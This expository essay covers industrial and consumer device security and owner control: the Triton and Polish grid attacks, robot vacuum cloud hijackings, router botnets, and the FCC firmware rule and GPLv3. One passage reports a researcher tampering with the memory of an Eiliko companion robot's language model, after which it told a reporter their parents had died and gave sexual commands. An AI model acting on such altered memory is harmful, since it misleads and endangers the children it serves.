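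Nearly all the advice issued after the attack gave the operator more to do. Schneider told its customers to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave them in program mode, and to display an alarm whenever the switch was in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advised removing the key and securing it, and the FBI recommended regular audits of the keys. These measures are sensible, but Petro Rabigh's existing alarm made no difference because the people who saw it had learned to dismiss it.

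A manufacturer could make controllers return to the safe position automatically. A spring could turn the key back to "run" when the engineer lets go, or a timer could close the programming window after an hour. Either would annoy an engineer in the middle of a long job, but that seems acceptable, since the alternative relies on tired people making a twenty-minute round trip to turn the key back for no visible benefit. The same goes for a household robot's developer switch, which few owners would remember to turn off after an afternoon of tinkering.

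### Stuxnet: a controller that reports normal readings

Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing the programs of the controllers that ran them. The operators kept seeing normal readings while the worm interfered with the machines, so they looked for faults in the centrifuges and had no reason to suspect anything else.

An owner who checks a machine by reading its own display depends on the software under suspicion. According to the prosecutors' account, Triton was meant to exploit this kind of dependence in the safety system. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* explains why this attracts attackers, who can push a plant into an unsafe state without the staff realising it if they reprogram both the ordinary controllers and the safety system. Idaho National Laboratory had demonstrated such a deception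 at least ten years before that article. Only a measurement that does not pass through the controller can expose the deception, such as a pressure gauge on the pipe or, for the software itself, attestation by a separate protected chip.

### Ukraine: firmware that nobody could restore from a distance

In December 2015 intruders took over the control centres of several Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the firmware in the small converters that linked substation equipment to the control centres. Operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive out and close them by hand. Power returned within hours, but restoring remote control took much longer because the converters could not receive new firmware over a connection that depended on the converters themselves.

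Destroying firmware is easier than subverting it because the attacker does not need a working replacement. To restore the machine, its owner needs a way to load firmware without the ruined software (usually a small loader fixed in the chip and reached by cable), a good copy of the firmware, and permission to install it. If the loader accepts only files that the manufacturer has signed, the owner can install the manufacturer's own release, provided they kept a copy or the company still supplies one. If the company has closed down, an owner who kept no copy may be unable to restore the machine even though its chip still works.

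### Poland: a signature check that nobody had switched on

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the intruders logged in to remote terminal units at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. The grid operator uses these controllers to monitor and command each site. Many were Hitachi models that still had their default passwords. The intruders uploaded corrupted firmware that made the units restart endlessly. The farms kept generating, but the grid operator could no longer see or control them.

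Hitachi had built a signature check that could have blocked that firmware, but customers had to activate it. The check was introduced in version 13.2.1, and of the four versions that CERT Polska lists at the affected farms, only 13.5.2.0 was newer. CERT Polska found that none of the units that supported the check had it switched on. Activating it might not have been enough, since a known flaw let attackers bypass the check until Hitachi fixed it in version 13.7.7, which none of the farms was running.

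Still, the intruders used easy methods, and small obstacles stopped them. Where a substation's control computer did not have the password they expected, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. On some protective relays, they deleted essential files using a factory account that, according to CERT Polska, would have been disabled if the installers had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

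CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos name a different group with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026), Dragos suspects Electrum, which it also holds responsible for the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reported in August that the same campaign had reached a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The intruders got there from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for its equipment. The network let any device contact any other, a configuration mistake that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland in its surveys.

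CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how that plant recovered. The intruders stopped three Siemens controllers and set a password on them so that the plant's staff could not restart or reprogram them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but customers never lost heat. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the logic from backups. The password was a feature meant to protect the owner. The owner regained control because someone standing at the controller could wipe it. A stricter design might have blocked that reset to deter theft.

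The reset also deleted the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that they were unrecoverable. As with the unplugged processors from Petro Rabigh, the repair destroyed the evidence. However, devices can be designed to keep their logs through a reset. The intruders had reset the wind farm's mobile router to cover their tracks, but it ran an older version of its software that kept an event log through a factory reset. Investigators used the log to reconstruct the route.

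A factory reset can also fail to restore a damaged controller. The intruders had entered the plant through a small controller, which they damaged by corrupting the table that describes how its storage is divided. Staff reset the controller, but this did not repair the table, and the controller never started again. According to The Record, Dragos also found that key equipment at a site it examined was beyond repair.

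### Do guards and engineers make the difference?

Someone who wants household robots locked down can object that none of this applies to homes. A refinery can accept the risk of machines that anyone with a key can reprogram because it has fences, guards, trained engineers and written procedures, which a family does not have.

Guards were little help at Petro Rabigh or in Poland, because the intruders came over the network. Engineers were more useful, but at Petro Rabigh they mistook the first shutdown, in June 2017, for a mechanical failure. Eight years later, staff at the smaller Polish plant made a similar mistake, assuming that a maintenance contractor had made an error. They reported the incident only for information, and CERT Polska opened an investigation because it knew of the other attacks that day. The staff had also begun repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruder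 was still connected to the network and more than two hours before the connection ended.

Many industrial sites have no guards or engineers. The Polish substations, for example, were unmanned. Dragos observes that small energy sites have tight budgets, are often too small for security rules to apply, and share the same configuration. In these respects they are more like a street of homes with the same model of robot than a refinery.

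Petro Rabigh had an independent controller that watched the process, compared the results from its own processors and stopped everything when they differed. A household robot may have no separate controller, and the safety filters on robots with learned behaviour often run on the same computer as the software they check. A humanoid is also harder to stop safely. A refinery can shut down to a state that its engineers planned in advance, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone.

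Household robots are also more exposed than industrial plants because units of the same model are alike. Dragos judged that Triton would not spread easily because each safety system is specific to its plant, and an attacker seeking to cause physical damage would need detailed knowledge of that plant's process. A flaw in one household robot usually affects every robot of that model, as UniPwn did for Unitree.

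The owner of a household robot is a few steps from it, not ten minutes away, so has much less reason to leave a switch in the wrong position. A physical switch would stop an intruder on the internet as well in a home as in a refinery, as long as the owner knows what the switch does. Owners of Unitree's Go2 did not know this about its button. The objection therefore supports giving household robots a separate safety controller and a switch that resets itself, but it is a weaker argument for taking the key away from the owner.

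### What industry has adopted

Schneider's newer controllers address most of what Triton exploited. According to the FBI, version 11.3, released in June 2018, fixed the flaw. ICS-CERT lists Tricon CX 11.4 as compliant with IEC 62443, the international standard for the security of industrial control systems. Dragos reports that newer models also require certificates to verify the identity of both the controller and the programming computer, and that Schneider removed two built-in accounts that customers could not delete from older models. The accounts gave administrators emergency access, so removing them locked out owners who had lost their password as well as attackers who had discovered the accounts.

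CISA is sceptical of the certificates because they are stored on the engineers' workstation, and an intruder who controls the workstation can use them to sign anything. The intruders at Petro Rabigh did control it. An owner key for a robot has the same problem if the owner keeps it on their everyday laptop. If the owner kept the key on a card in a drawer and the robot also required a turn of the switch, an attacker would have to defeat two unrelated protections.

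The manufacturer can sign firmware for every customer, but only the plant can sign its own logic, because only the plant writes it. That division is a reasonable model for robots, with the manufacturer responsible for the lowest layer and the owner free to program above it. But it depends on the firmware confining the owner's programs, and Schneider's firmware failed to do so. Triton was installed as an ordinary control program, then used a flaw in the firmware to escape the space reserved for such programs and alter the firmware itself. If the firmware had confined it properly, the attackers could still have used the switch left in the wrong position to change the refinery's safety logic, but they could not have taken control of the whole machine.

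Protection is available far more widely than it is used. In 2022, nearly five years after the attack, the FBI warned that older, vulnerable Triconex controllers were still in service. Plants keep such equipment for decades because replacing it means a shutdown and new safety tests. The attack on the Polish farms showed that even a recent controller may have its protection turned off. After that attack, US agencies advised operators to plan for devices that stop working completely, to change default passwords immediately, and to require their suppliers to enforce such changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

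Owners' ability to inspect their own controllers has not improved as much. Schneider offered a service to detect Triton, but even customers who gathered the data themselves had to send it to Schneider for analysis. From February 2019, customers needed a paid support contract to use the service. The detection rule that the US government published works on ordinary computers and cannot examine the controller.

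Hitachi's decision to leave signature checking off by default is harder to defend than most of these compromises. Utilities write their own logic but hardly ever their own firmware, so they would have lost almost no control if the check had been on from the start. An owner who wanted to install other firmware could have turned the check off, preferably with a switch on the unit.

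## Robot vacuums: the maker's cloud and the owner's replacement software

A robot vacuum usually receives its commands from a server that its manufacturer runs. When the owner presses "start" in the phone app, the command goes to the manufacturer's cloud service, which passes it on over a connection that the vacuum opened itself. Home routers normally block connections from outside, so this is the easiest way to let owners start the vacuum while they are away. Camera images and maps of the home often travel the same way. An intruder who gains access to the cloud service can therefore command a vacuum without changing its firmware, and the manufacturer can change or stop a vacuum it has already sold. Some owners have responded by replacing the cloud service with software they run themselves.

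### Ecovacs: reused passwords and a PIN that only the app checked

On 24 May 2024 a stranger took control of the lawyer Daniel Swenson's Deebot X2, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in his Minnesota home. According to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), Swenson saw in the app that somebody was using the camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum. Almost at once it moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. The same day somebody used another X2 to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Five days later a voice shouted abuse through a third X2, in El Paso, until its owner unplugged it. Nobody outside the company knows how many other vacuums were taken over.

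Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which attackers try usernames and passwords stolen from one website on another. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that the company had seen 90 times the usual number of log-in attempts, all from one device and location, and had blocked that address. Credential stuffing would explain why the victims lived so far apart. It is a weaker explanation for how the intruder got back in after Swenson changed his password, unless Ecovacs's service left the old session open.

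A four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the camera and remote control even if someone stole the owner's password. But in December 2023, the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown at a hacker conference that the phone app checked the PIN but the server and the vacuum did not, so anyone who could connect without the official app could bypass it. They had warned Ecovacs before they went public. The company later said it had fixed the flaw, but Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient.

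Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson also found weaknesses in the devices themselves. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* (2025) reports that the base stations of several models installed firmware updates without validating them, and that predictable keys protected the link between vacuum and base station. Ecovacs had updates ready for every affected model by July 2025, and CISA knew of no attacks using the flaws.

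### One owner's credentials, thousands of vacuums

The Ecovacs intruder apparently needed a separate password for each home, but in February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal used his own password to access robot vacuums in thousands of homes. According to the technology site TechSpot, Azdoufal is head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties.

Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo, a roughly $2,000 vacuum from the drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the Romo communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could view live camera feeds, switch on microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He told The Verge, which contacted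 DJI.

DJI repaired its service with updates on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners. DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the fault itself in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it, and that it saw no evidence of misuse. Some of its power stations had the same problem. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic, which DroneXL (2026), a news site that covers the company, calls true but irrelevant. The encryption protected data on its way to the server, but the server let any logged-in device read everyone's data. DJI separately paid $30,000 to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email. By late February, DJI had also fixed a weakness in the camera's PIN, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

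Shark's vacuums had much the same fault on a larger scale. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to a cloud service hosted by Amazon. A researcher known as tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands with root access to others in the same Amazon region. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who calls this a confusion of authentication with authorisation. The service authenticated each vacuum as a genuine Shark but did not check whether it was authorised to send commands to another vacuum.

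In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums sent replies linked to the command feature. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes him as writing, "It is difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices." He took control only of vacuums he had bought, and there is no public evidence of criminal use.

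Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives tokay0's account of SharkNinja's response. He reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and the company promised a fix by 10 July but missed that date. He then published his findings, and SharkNinja repaired its service on 20 July. The company had also questioned whether the flaw deserved a CVE entry. If manufacturers keep faults in their own servers out of the CVE list, counts of robot flaws will omit some of the faults that expose the most machines.

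### Why a lock on the robot does not help

Secure boot would not have stopped the DJI or Shark attack, because genuine software was carrying out commands that arrived through the genuine service. Better tamper resistance might have made it harder to extract the certificate from a Shark vacuum, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and can buy a vacuum and work on it for as long as necessary. The remedy is to make each credential work for only one machine. Unitree's cloud service failed in a similar way when it gave any account holder the key to any G1.

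Yarbo, which makes lawn and snow-clearing robots, made a worse mistake by using the same root credentials across its fleet. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found the hidden service in Unitree's Go1, reported additional flaws at Yarbo. In a follow-up to its May 2026 advisory, Yarbo wrote that it had withdrawn the shared root and remote-support credentials and removed others from its phone app, but was still building a system to give each robot its own credentials.

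An attacker who controls a robot's cloud service may be able to cause harm without commanding the motors or changing the firmware. Eiliko is a small companion robot from Energize Lab that talks to its owner using a large language model. After his work on the Romo, Azdoufal found that he could read 13 million Eiliko conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots, as well as more than 31,000 profiles of children. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a test by The Verge on one robot that a reporter had bought. Azdoufal altered the robot's stored memory and the way its language model responded. It then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards held, and it still warned against getting into a stranger's car.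 Azdoufal says an attacker could have changed every Eiliko at the same time, though he demonstrated the changes on only one. Energize Lab would not answer questions.

Centralised control does make repairs easier to deliver. DJI fixed its security hole for every owner within weeks of finding it, and neither DJI nor SharkNinja had to wait for owners to install anything. But owners can't make such a repair themselves. For more than four months, Shark owners could have protected themselves only by taking the vacuum off the internet, and almost none of them knew there was a reason to.

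Azdoufal and tokay0 both found these faults while examining vacuums they had bought. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, worries that AI coding tools let people with little technical knowledge find and exploit such flaws. The worry is fair, but the same tools let more owners check what their robots do, and so far the people known to have used them on vacuums have reported what they found.

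### What Valetudo replaces and what it keeps

Valetudo is free software, written mainly by Sören Beye, that replaces the manufacturer's cloud for a robot vacuum. It runs on the vacuum itself. The manufacturer's programs still drive the wheels, read the sensors and build the map, but they exchange messages with Valetudo instead of the cloud. The owner gives commands from a web page on the home network or through home-automation software. The manufacturer's app stops working because it reaches the vacuum through the cloud.

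Installing Valetudo changes who can send the vacuum instructions over the internet, but it doesn't replace all of the firmware. Most of the code on the vacuum is still the manufacturer's, and any faults in that code remain.

Vacuum makers don't provide a way to install programs, so an owner who wants Valetudo first needs root access. With it, the owner can write Valetudo into the vacuum's storage, make it start with the system and redirect the manufacturer's programs to it. Running a substitute server elsewhere in the house generally doesn't work, because many vacuums share a secret with the manufacturer's cloud and reject servers that don't have it. Reading that secret from the vacuum's storage also takes root access. Owners usually get root access by exploiting a security weakness or using a debugging connection left over from the factory, and they often have to open the case to do it.

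Valetudo's documentation includes a page of reasons not to use the software, on which Beye asks users not to talk other people into it. Valetudo suits people who are comfortable with Linux, can do without some of the original app's features, and accept that a mistake during installation may leave the vacuum unable to start.

### How manufacturers closed the route

Rooting a vacuum used to be easier. In 2017 Giese and Daniel Wegemer showed that they could install altered firmware on an early Xiaomi vacuum over the home network, without opening the case. The vacuum did not require updates to carry the manufacturer's signature, and neither did Unitree's robots years later. Manufacturers then blocked such updates, so owners had to open the case and connect a cable. Some newer models combine signed updates with secure boot and encrypted storage. Even owners who take these vacuums apart may be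 unable to run altered software unless someone finds a flaw in the earliest stages of start-up.

Each of these measures protects ordinary households. An update process that accepts unsigned files endangers people who have never heard of Valetudo, and manufacturers still make this mistake, as Ecovacs did with its base stations. But the manufacturers closed the unofficial route to replacing the software without opening an official one, such as an owner key that the vacuum accepts after someone holds down a button on it. People who want local control now have to choose a model because it is known to be insecure.

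### The iLife vacuum that stopped working

In October 2025 the engineer Harishankar Narayanan published an account of problems with his iLife A11 vacuum. He had noticed that it was constantly sending data to its manufacturer, so he blocked the address that received its logs but left the one for updates open. A few days later the vacuum would not start. It worked when the service centre tested it, ran at his home for a few days and stopped again. This happened several times, and then the warranty expired.

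Narayanan took the vacuum apart, got root access and read its logs. He found a command sent from outside at the moment the vacuum stopped, and a program that gave the manufacturer remote root access. When he reversed the change the command had made, the vacuum started again. He concluded that iLife had the ability to disable devices remotely and "used it against me for blocking their data collection".

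The evidence that the manufacturer could disable the vacuum remotely is stronger than the evidence about its motive. Remote root access would let a manufacturer disable almost any device, and the vacuum's recovery suggests that software, not a broken part, had stopped it. But the story rests on one owner's reading of one vacuum's logs. A botched remote repair could leave the same trace, as could a rule that automatically suspends any unit that stops reporting. Buyers may not care much whether the shutdown was deliberate, automatic or accidental, since in each case the vacuum fails because its owner kept data at home.

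Remote disabling can also serve owners, as when a dealer used it on tractors that Russian troops had stolen in Ukraine. Narayanan's case shows why it matters who can reverse a shutdown. He could get his vacuum working again because iLife had left its internals open, but an owner of one of the newer locked models would have had a dead machine and an expired warranty.

### When the manufacturer disappears

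Neato Robotics, an American vacuum maker owned by the German company Vorwerk, closed in 2023. Vorwerk promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years. In October 2025, less than halfway through that period, it told customers it was shutting the service down, citing newer security and compliance requirements. The vacuums still clean when somebody presses the button on top, but their owners lost the app, schedules and maps they had paid for. Vorwerk understandably didn't want to run an ageing server with access to people's homes, but it could have released the software that owners needed to run their own.

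Embodied made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children that depended on the company's servers to hold a conversation. When Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it first told parents that the robots would stop working. It then sent out an update that let a Moxie connect to a server of the owner's choice, and parents could run a free server program called OpenMoxie on a home computer. They still had to pay an outside company for the language model, and they had to install the update before Embodied's servers shut down.

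The last update matters most because owners of a locked robot cannot redirect it themselves. The manufacturer can do it for all of them with one signed release, but only while it still has its signing key, its servers and a few engineers. A company in its final weeks may have none of these available, so it would be safer to write and test that release when the robot first goes on sale. iRobot went bankrupt but kept its app running under new owners, so Roomba buyers have not needed such a release.

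### Is local control safer?

Local control removes the faults that exposed the Romo and Shark vacuums. Without a shared server, an intruder has to attack homes one at a time, and the manufacturer can't look through the camera or switch the vacuum off. The vacuum also keeps working if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

Replacement software does not remove flaws in the vacuum itself. Giese and Luedtke found a Bluetooth flaw in the Ecovacs X2 that gave complete access from more than 100 metres away, and a vacuum with such a flaw would be just as exposed without the cloud. The owner also takes over jobs that the manufacturer did automatically, though badly. They have to notice and install new releases, and on a rooted vacuum a firmware update from the manufacturer may remove the root access. They also have to keep the control page off the public internet. To start the vacuum from the office, they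 can set up a private encrypted connection to the home network. Making the control page public is quicker but lets strangers in. The owner also has to trust a small volunteer project in place of a company. The project's code is public, which helps, but few users will read it.

The published figures can't show which risk is larger. The 7,000 Romos and 674,000 Sharks are counts of machines that a fault could or might have reached, while the known hostile takeovers of vacuums affected only a handful of Ecovacs owners. There is no comparable count of intrusions for vacuums running Valetudo, and a low one would prove little, because the people who install it are more careful than average and too few to attract criminals. The argument for local control therefore rests on how the systems work. I expect local control to be safer for a competent owner, because it removes the only kind of fault that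 can hit a whole fleet in one evening. It is much less clear whether it is safer for someone who would install the software once and forget it.

Local control that the manufacturer supports would serve most households better. Several manufacturers let a home hub start and stop their vacuums over the local network through Matter, a shared smart-home standard, although the vacuum normally stays connected to the cloud as well. DJI has announced a "Local Data Mode" for the Romo that would process video and maps without uploading them, and DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists it as "coming soon". If the Romo still takes commands from DJI's servers in that mode, another fault like February's could let a stranger drive it, though there would be no stored maps to steal. Owners would also have to take DJI's word that the mode works as promised, and checking that requires the kind of access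 that Azdoufal had to work out for himself.

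## Wi-Fi routers: botnets, open firmware and the radio rule

Owners were replacing the software on their Wi-Fi routers more than ten years before Valetudo. In 2003 Linksys, which had built a router on the free operating system Linux, published the firmware's source code because the licence required it. The developers of DD-WRT, a replacement firmware for many routers, trace their code to that release, and a similar project, OpenWrt, began in 2004. Since then, attackers have hijacked hundreds of thousands of routers, and a regulator has pressed manufacturers to stop owners from modifying them.

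### Mirai, VPNFilter and Cyclops Blink

A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that one operator commands. The Mirai botnet appeared on 1 August 2016 and took over cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) describes how each infected device contacted random internet addresses and, wherever it found a log-in prompt, tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. Mirai had nearly 65,000 devices after 20 hours and peaked at 600,000 in late November. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic. On 21 October they disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter by attacking Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites.

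Mirai ran only in working memory, so a restart removed it. CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (2016) advised owners to disconnect the device, restart it and change the default password before reconnecting, since Mirai could otherwise return quickly. But the security company Flashpoint found that recorders and cameras with components from the Chinese manufacturer XiongMai had a password fixed in the firmware, which owners had no practical way to change.

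A later version of Mirai entered home routers through a flaw in the interface that internet providers use to manage them, and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016. The company could update the routers automatically, so it repaired them quickly with little effort from customers.

VPNFilter, which the security research group Cisco Talos (2018) made public in May 2018, was harder to remove. Talos estimated that it had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries, including devices made by Linksys, MikroTik, Netgear and TP-Link. Talos had no proof of how the intruders got in, but every affected model had publicly known flaws, and many had default passwords. A small first stage of the malware altered the device's stored settings to survive a restart, then downloaded a second stage that could collect files and run commands. Some versions could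 also overwrite part of the firmware and leave the device unusable, and most victims would have had no way to repair it.

The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* asked every owner of a home or small-office router to restart it. Restarting removed the malware's second stage but left the first, which would then try to download the second again. The FBI had taken over one of the addresses used for this download, so investigators could identify infected routers when they restarted. Talos also recommended a factory reset, and US-CERT's *Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* (2018) advised owners to turn off management from the internet and install the latest firmware. According to CISA's *New Sandworm Malware Cyclops Blink Replaces VPNFilter*, more than a third of the original first-stage infections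 still remained in January 2021.

By then the group responsible, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, had moved on to the Cyclops Blink botnet, which mostly infected business firewalls made by the American company WatchGuard. WatchGuard's *Important Detection and Remediation Actions for Cyclops Blink State-Sponsored Botnet* says that about 1% of the company's active firewalls were affected, and that only those whose owners had opened the management page to the whole internet were at risk. CISA agrees on the second point.

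The Cyclops Blink malware could survive an official firmware update on the WatchGuard firewalls it infected. *Cyclops Blink* (2022), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the firewalls checked each update by computing a tag with a key stored in the device. Malware with root access could therefore add itself to a genuine update and compute a new tag that passed the check. Unitree's updates relied on a shared key in much the same way, and signatures would have prevented the forgery in both cases. But NCSC expected the attackers to find another way to persist even if WatchGuard fixed this flaw, because they could already rewrite the files on the device, including the installer. Preventing that requires a chain of checks that starts from a root of trust.

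WatchGuard responded with a removal tool and new mandatory firmware protection. An attacker who already had high-level access could still get past the protection's integrity check with a specially made update package, a flaw that WatchGuard (2026) has since fixed.

Three weeks after the public warning, most of the compromised devices were still infected, according to the Justice Department. In March 2022 the FBI used a court order to remove the malware from the privately owned devices that controlled the others, and to close the management ports that the attackers had used. It notified the owners and let them undo the port change by restarting their devices.

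### The infected devices ran factory firmware

The investigators traced all three botnets to faults in the manufacturers' own firmware or settings, and none reported that owners had made their devices vulnerable by installing OpenWrt or DD-WRT. Blocking replacement firmware would therefore have done little to keep the intruders out, although a well-designed start-up check would have made Cyclops Blink much easier to remove.

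This doesn't prove that replacement firmware is safer, because its users, like Valetudo's, are few and careful. Antonakakis and colleagues could also identify the device type or maker in only 31.5% of their scan records. Volunteer projects make serious mistakes too. In December 2024 the security researcher RyotaK showed that OpenWrt's service for building custom updates shortened its file fingerprints to 12 characters, making it feasible to find two requests with the same fingerprint. Combined with a second flaw, this could have led the service to deliver a malicious image to an owner who requested a genuine one. The project fixed the service within hours of the report, but owners who don't build their own replacement firmware still depend on someone else's servers.

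### The radio rule

The US rule that threatened OpenWrt was meant to prevent radio interference, and came before any of these botnets made the news. Some airport weather radars share the 5 GHz band with Wi-Fi. A router using the radars' frequencies must listen for radar and switch channels if it detects any. The US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), found that users who had illegally modified equipment that lacked this function were a major cause of interference. In April 2014 it required manufacturers to secure the software of 5 GHz devices against modification. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015) set June 2015 as the deadline for new models and barred the marketing of models approved under the old rules after June 2016.

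The FCC's March 2015 guidance to manufacturers covered more than radio settings. According to the prpl Foundation (2015), an industry group that promotes open-source software for embedded devices, the FCC asked applicants to describe how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". The easiest satisfactory answer was that nobody could install such firmware. At least one manufacturer answered in its application that neither users nor installers could modify the software.

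The digital-rights group EFF and a coalition called Save WiFi campaigned against the restrictions, and more than 1,000 people commented on a related proposal through EFF's website. In November 2015 Julius Knapp, who headed the FCC's engineering office, replied that the agency had not meant to require blocking open-source firmware. The FCC reworded the guidance to cover only changes that would take the radio outside its approved limits. The new wording allowed manufacturers to build open routers but gave them no reason to do so.

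Several TP-Link routers had a setting in the company's own firmware that let users choose another country, and so transmit on some 2.4 GHz channels at more power than the US allows. According to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016), TP-Link fixed this by blocking every software change, including the installation of third-party firmware that might have improved security.

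The FCC thought this went too far. In the August 2016 settlement, TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to work with open-source developers and Wi-Fi chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) notes that the violation concerned the 2.4 GHz band, but the FCC used the settlement to loosen a firmware lock that came from the 5 GHz rule. EFF described the result as a requirement to allow third-party firmware, while CommLawBlog described it more modestly as a promise by TP-Link to cooperate and share information. Such a promise is hard to enforce, and it bound only one company.

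### Can a manufacturer lock one function?

The FCC's *U-NII Device Security* lists only a few settings to protect: frequency, power, antenna type, radar detection, receiver thresholds, and the country code that selects some of them. An owner can change almost everything else in a router, such as its firewall, passwords, parental controls and log-in page, without changing any of these.

Locking only the radio requires preventing the rest of the software from changing the radio's limits. For example, the limits can be stored in separate memory and enforced by the radio chip, which then blocks excessive power levels regardless of the operating system's settings. Linksys took roughly this approach. In May 2016 it told Ars Technica that it had worked with the chip maker Marvell and OpenWrt developers to keep the radio data of its WRT routers outside the main firmware. Those routers could meet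 the FCC's rule and still accept OpenWrt. Asus also said it would keep supporting people who modified its routers, according to Techdirt.

Locking the whole device is cheaper than locking only the radio. A full lock needs one signature check on one file, while separating the radio takes a suitable chip, help from the chip's maker, and engineers to maintain the separation in later versions. The FCC could also fine a company between $16,000 and $160,000 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, whereas locking out owners normally cost the company nothing. Manufacturers selling cheap routers on thin margins therefore had strong reasons to lock everything. Linksys had a reason to pay for the separation because it had customers who bought its WRT routers specifically to modify them.

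A robot maker could limit force and speed in a similar way. The motor controllers could refuse commands that exceed the limits and accept only signed firmware, while the main computer remained open to the owner. The law could also require this separation. US drone rules already protect a drone's identification broadcast from tampering, and European radio rules provide for checks on the software that controls a transmitter.

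The comparison between routers and robots is imperfect. A regulator can set a maximum power for each Wi-Fi channel, and a transmitter that stays below it does no unlawful harm, but robots have no equivalent number. A force that is harmless against a cupboard door can injure a toddler, and a robot can drop a pan of boiling water without exceeding any limit. Locked motor controllers would reduce the severity of many injuries but would not prevent other kinds of harm, and only the manufacturer could fix a flaw in them.

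### The GPL's installation clause

Free-software authors tried to use copyright to secure owners' access. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone may use, change and pass on a program, but whoever distributes it must also offer the source code. TiVo, which made television recorders, published the source code of the GPL programs it used but designed its recorders to reject altered copies. In June 2007 the Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the licence, which prohibits this practice in consumer products.

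Under section 6 of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a company that sells a consumer product containing a covered program must also supply "Installation Information", the methods, procedures and authorisation keys the buyer needs to install and run a modified version on that product. The company may not make the program stop working merely because somebody changed it. It can keep its own signing key secret if it gives buyers another way to install and run modified versions, such as making the product accept the owner's key.

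The clause covers goods normally used in the home and anything designed to be built into one, but not equipment whose only significant use is commercial, such as a refinery's controllers. Doubtful cases count as consumer products, so a laboratory robot that some families also buy might qualify, even if most units go to universities. The clause does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software, so a company that wants to use this exception must give up its own ability to update the product. The company doesn't have to support or update a modified product, and it may refuse network access to one whose modification seriously harms the network or breaks its rules. A robot maker that cut modified robots off from its cloud on these grounds would have to show such harm or a breach of the rules.

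The licence covers only programs whose authors chose it, and only copyright holders can be sure of standing to enforce it. Linux remains under version 2, partly because its creator, Linus Torvalds, objected to the installation clause. Version 2 requires distributors to supply the scripts that control installation but does not mention keys, and lawyers disagree about how much this entitles the owner to. BusyBox, the set of basic tools in most router firmware, also uses version 2. A manufacturer can therefore build a whole router, or the base of a robot, without accepting the clause. The clause is still compatible with locking a single function, because it applies only to the covered program. A radio chip or motor controller running separate firmware can stay locked while the owner replaces the software above it.

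### The OpenWrt One

In November 2024 the OpenWrt project and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, released the OpenWrt One, a router designed for modification. It cost about $89 with a case. The Chinese company Banana Pi manufactures it, and it passed the FCC's compliance tests. It comes with OpenWrt installed, and the owner has root access from the start. Its radio chip still runs closed firmware from the chip's maker, MediaTek.

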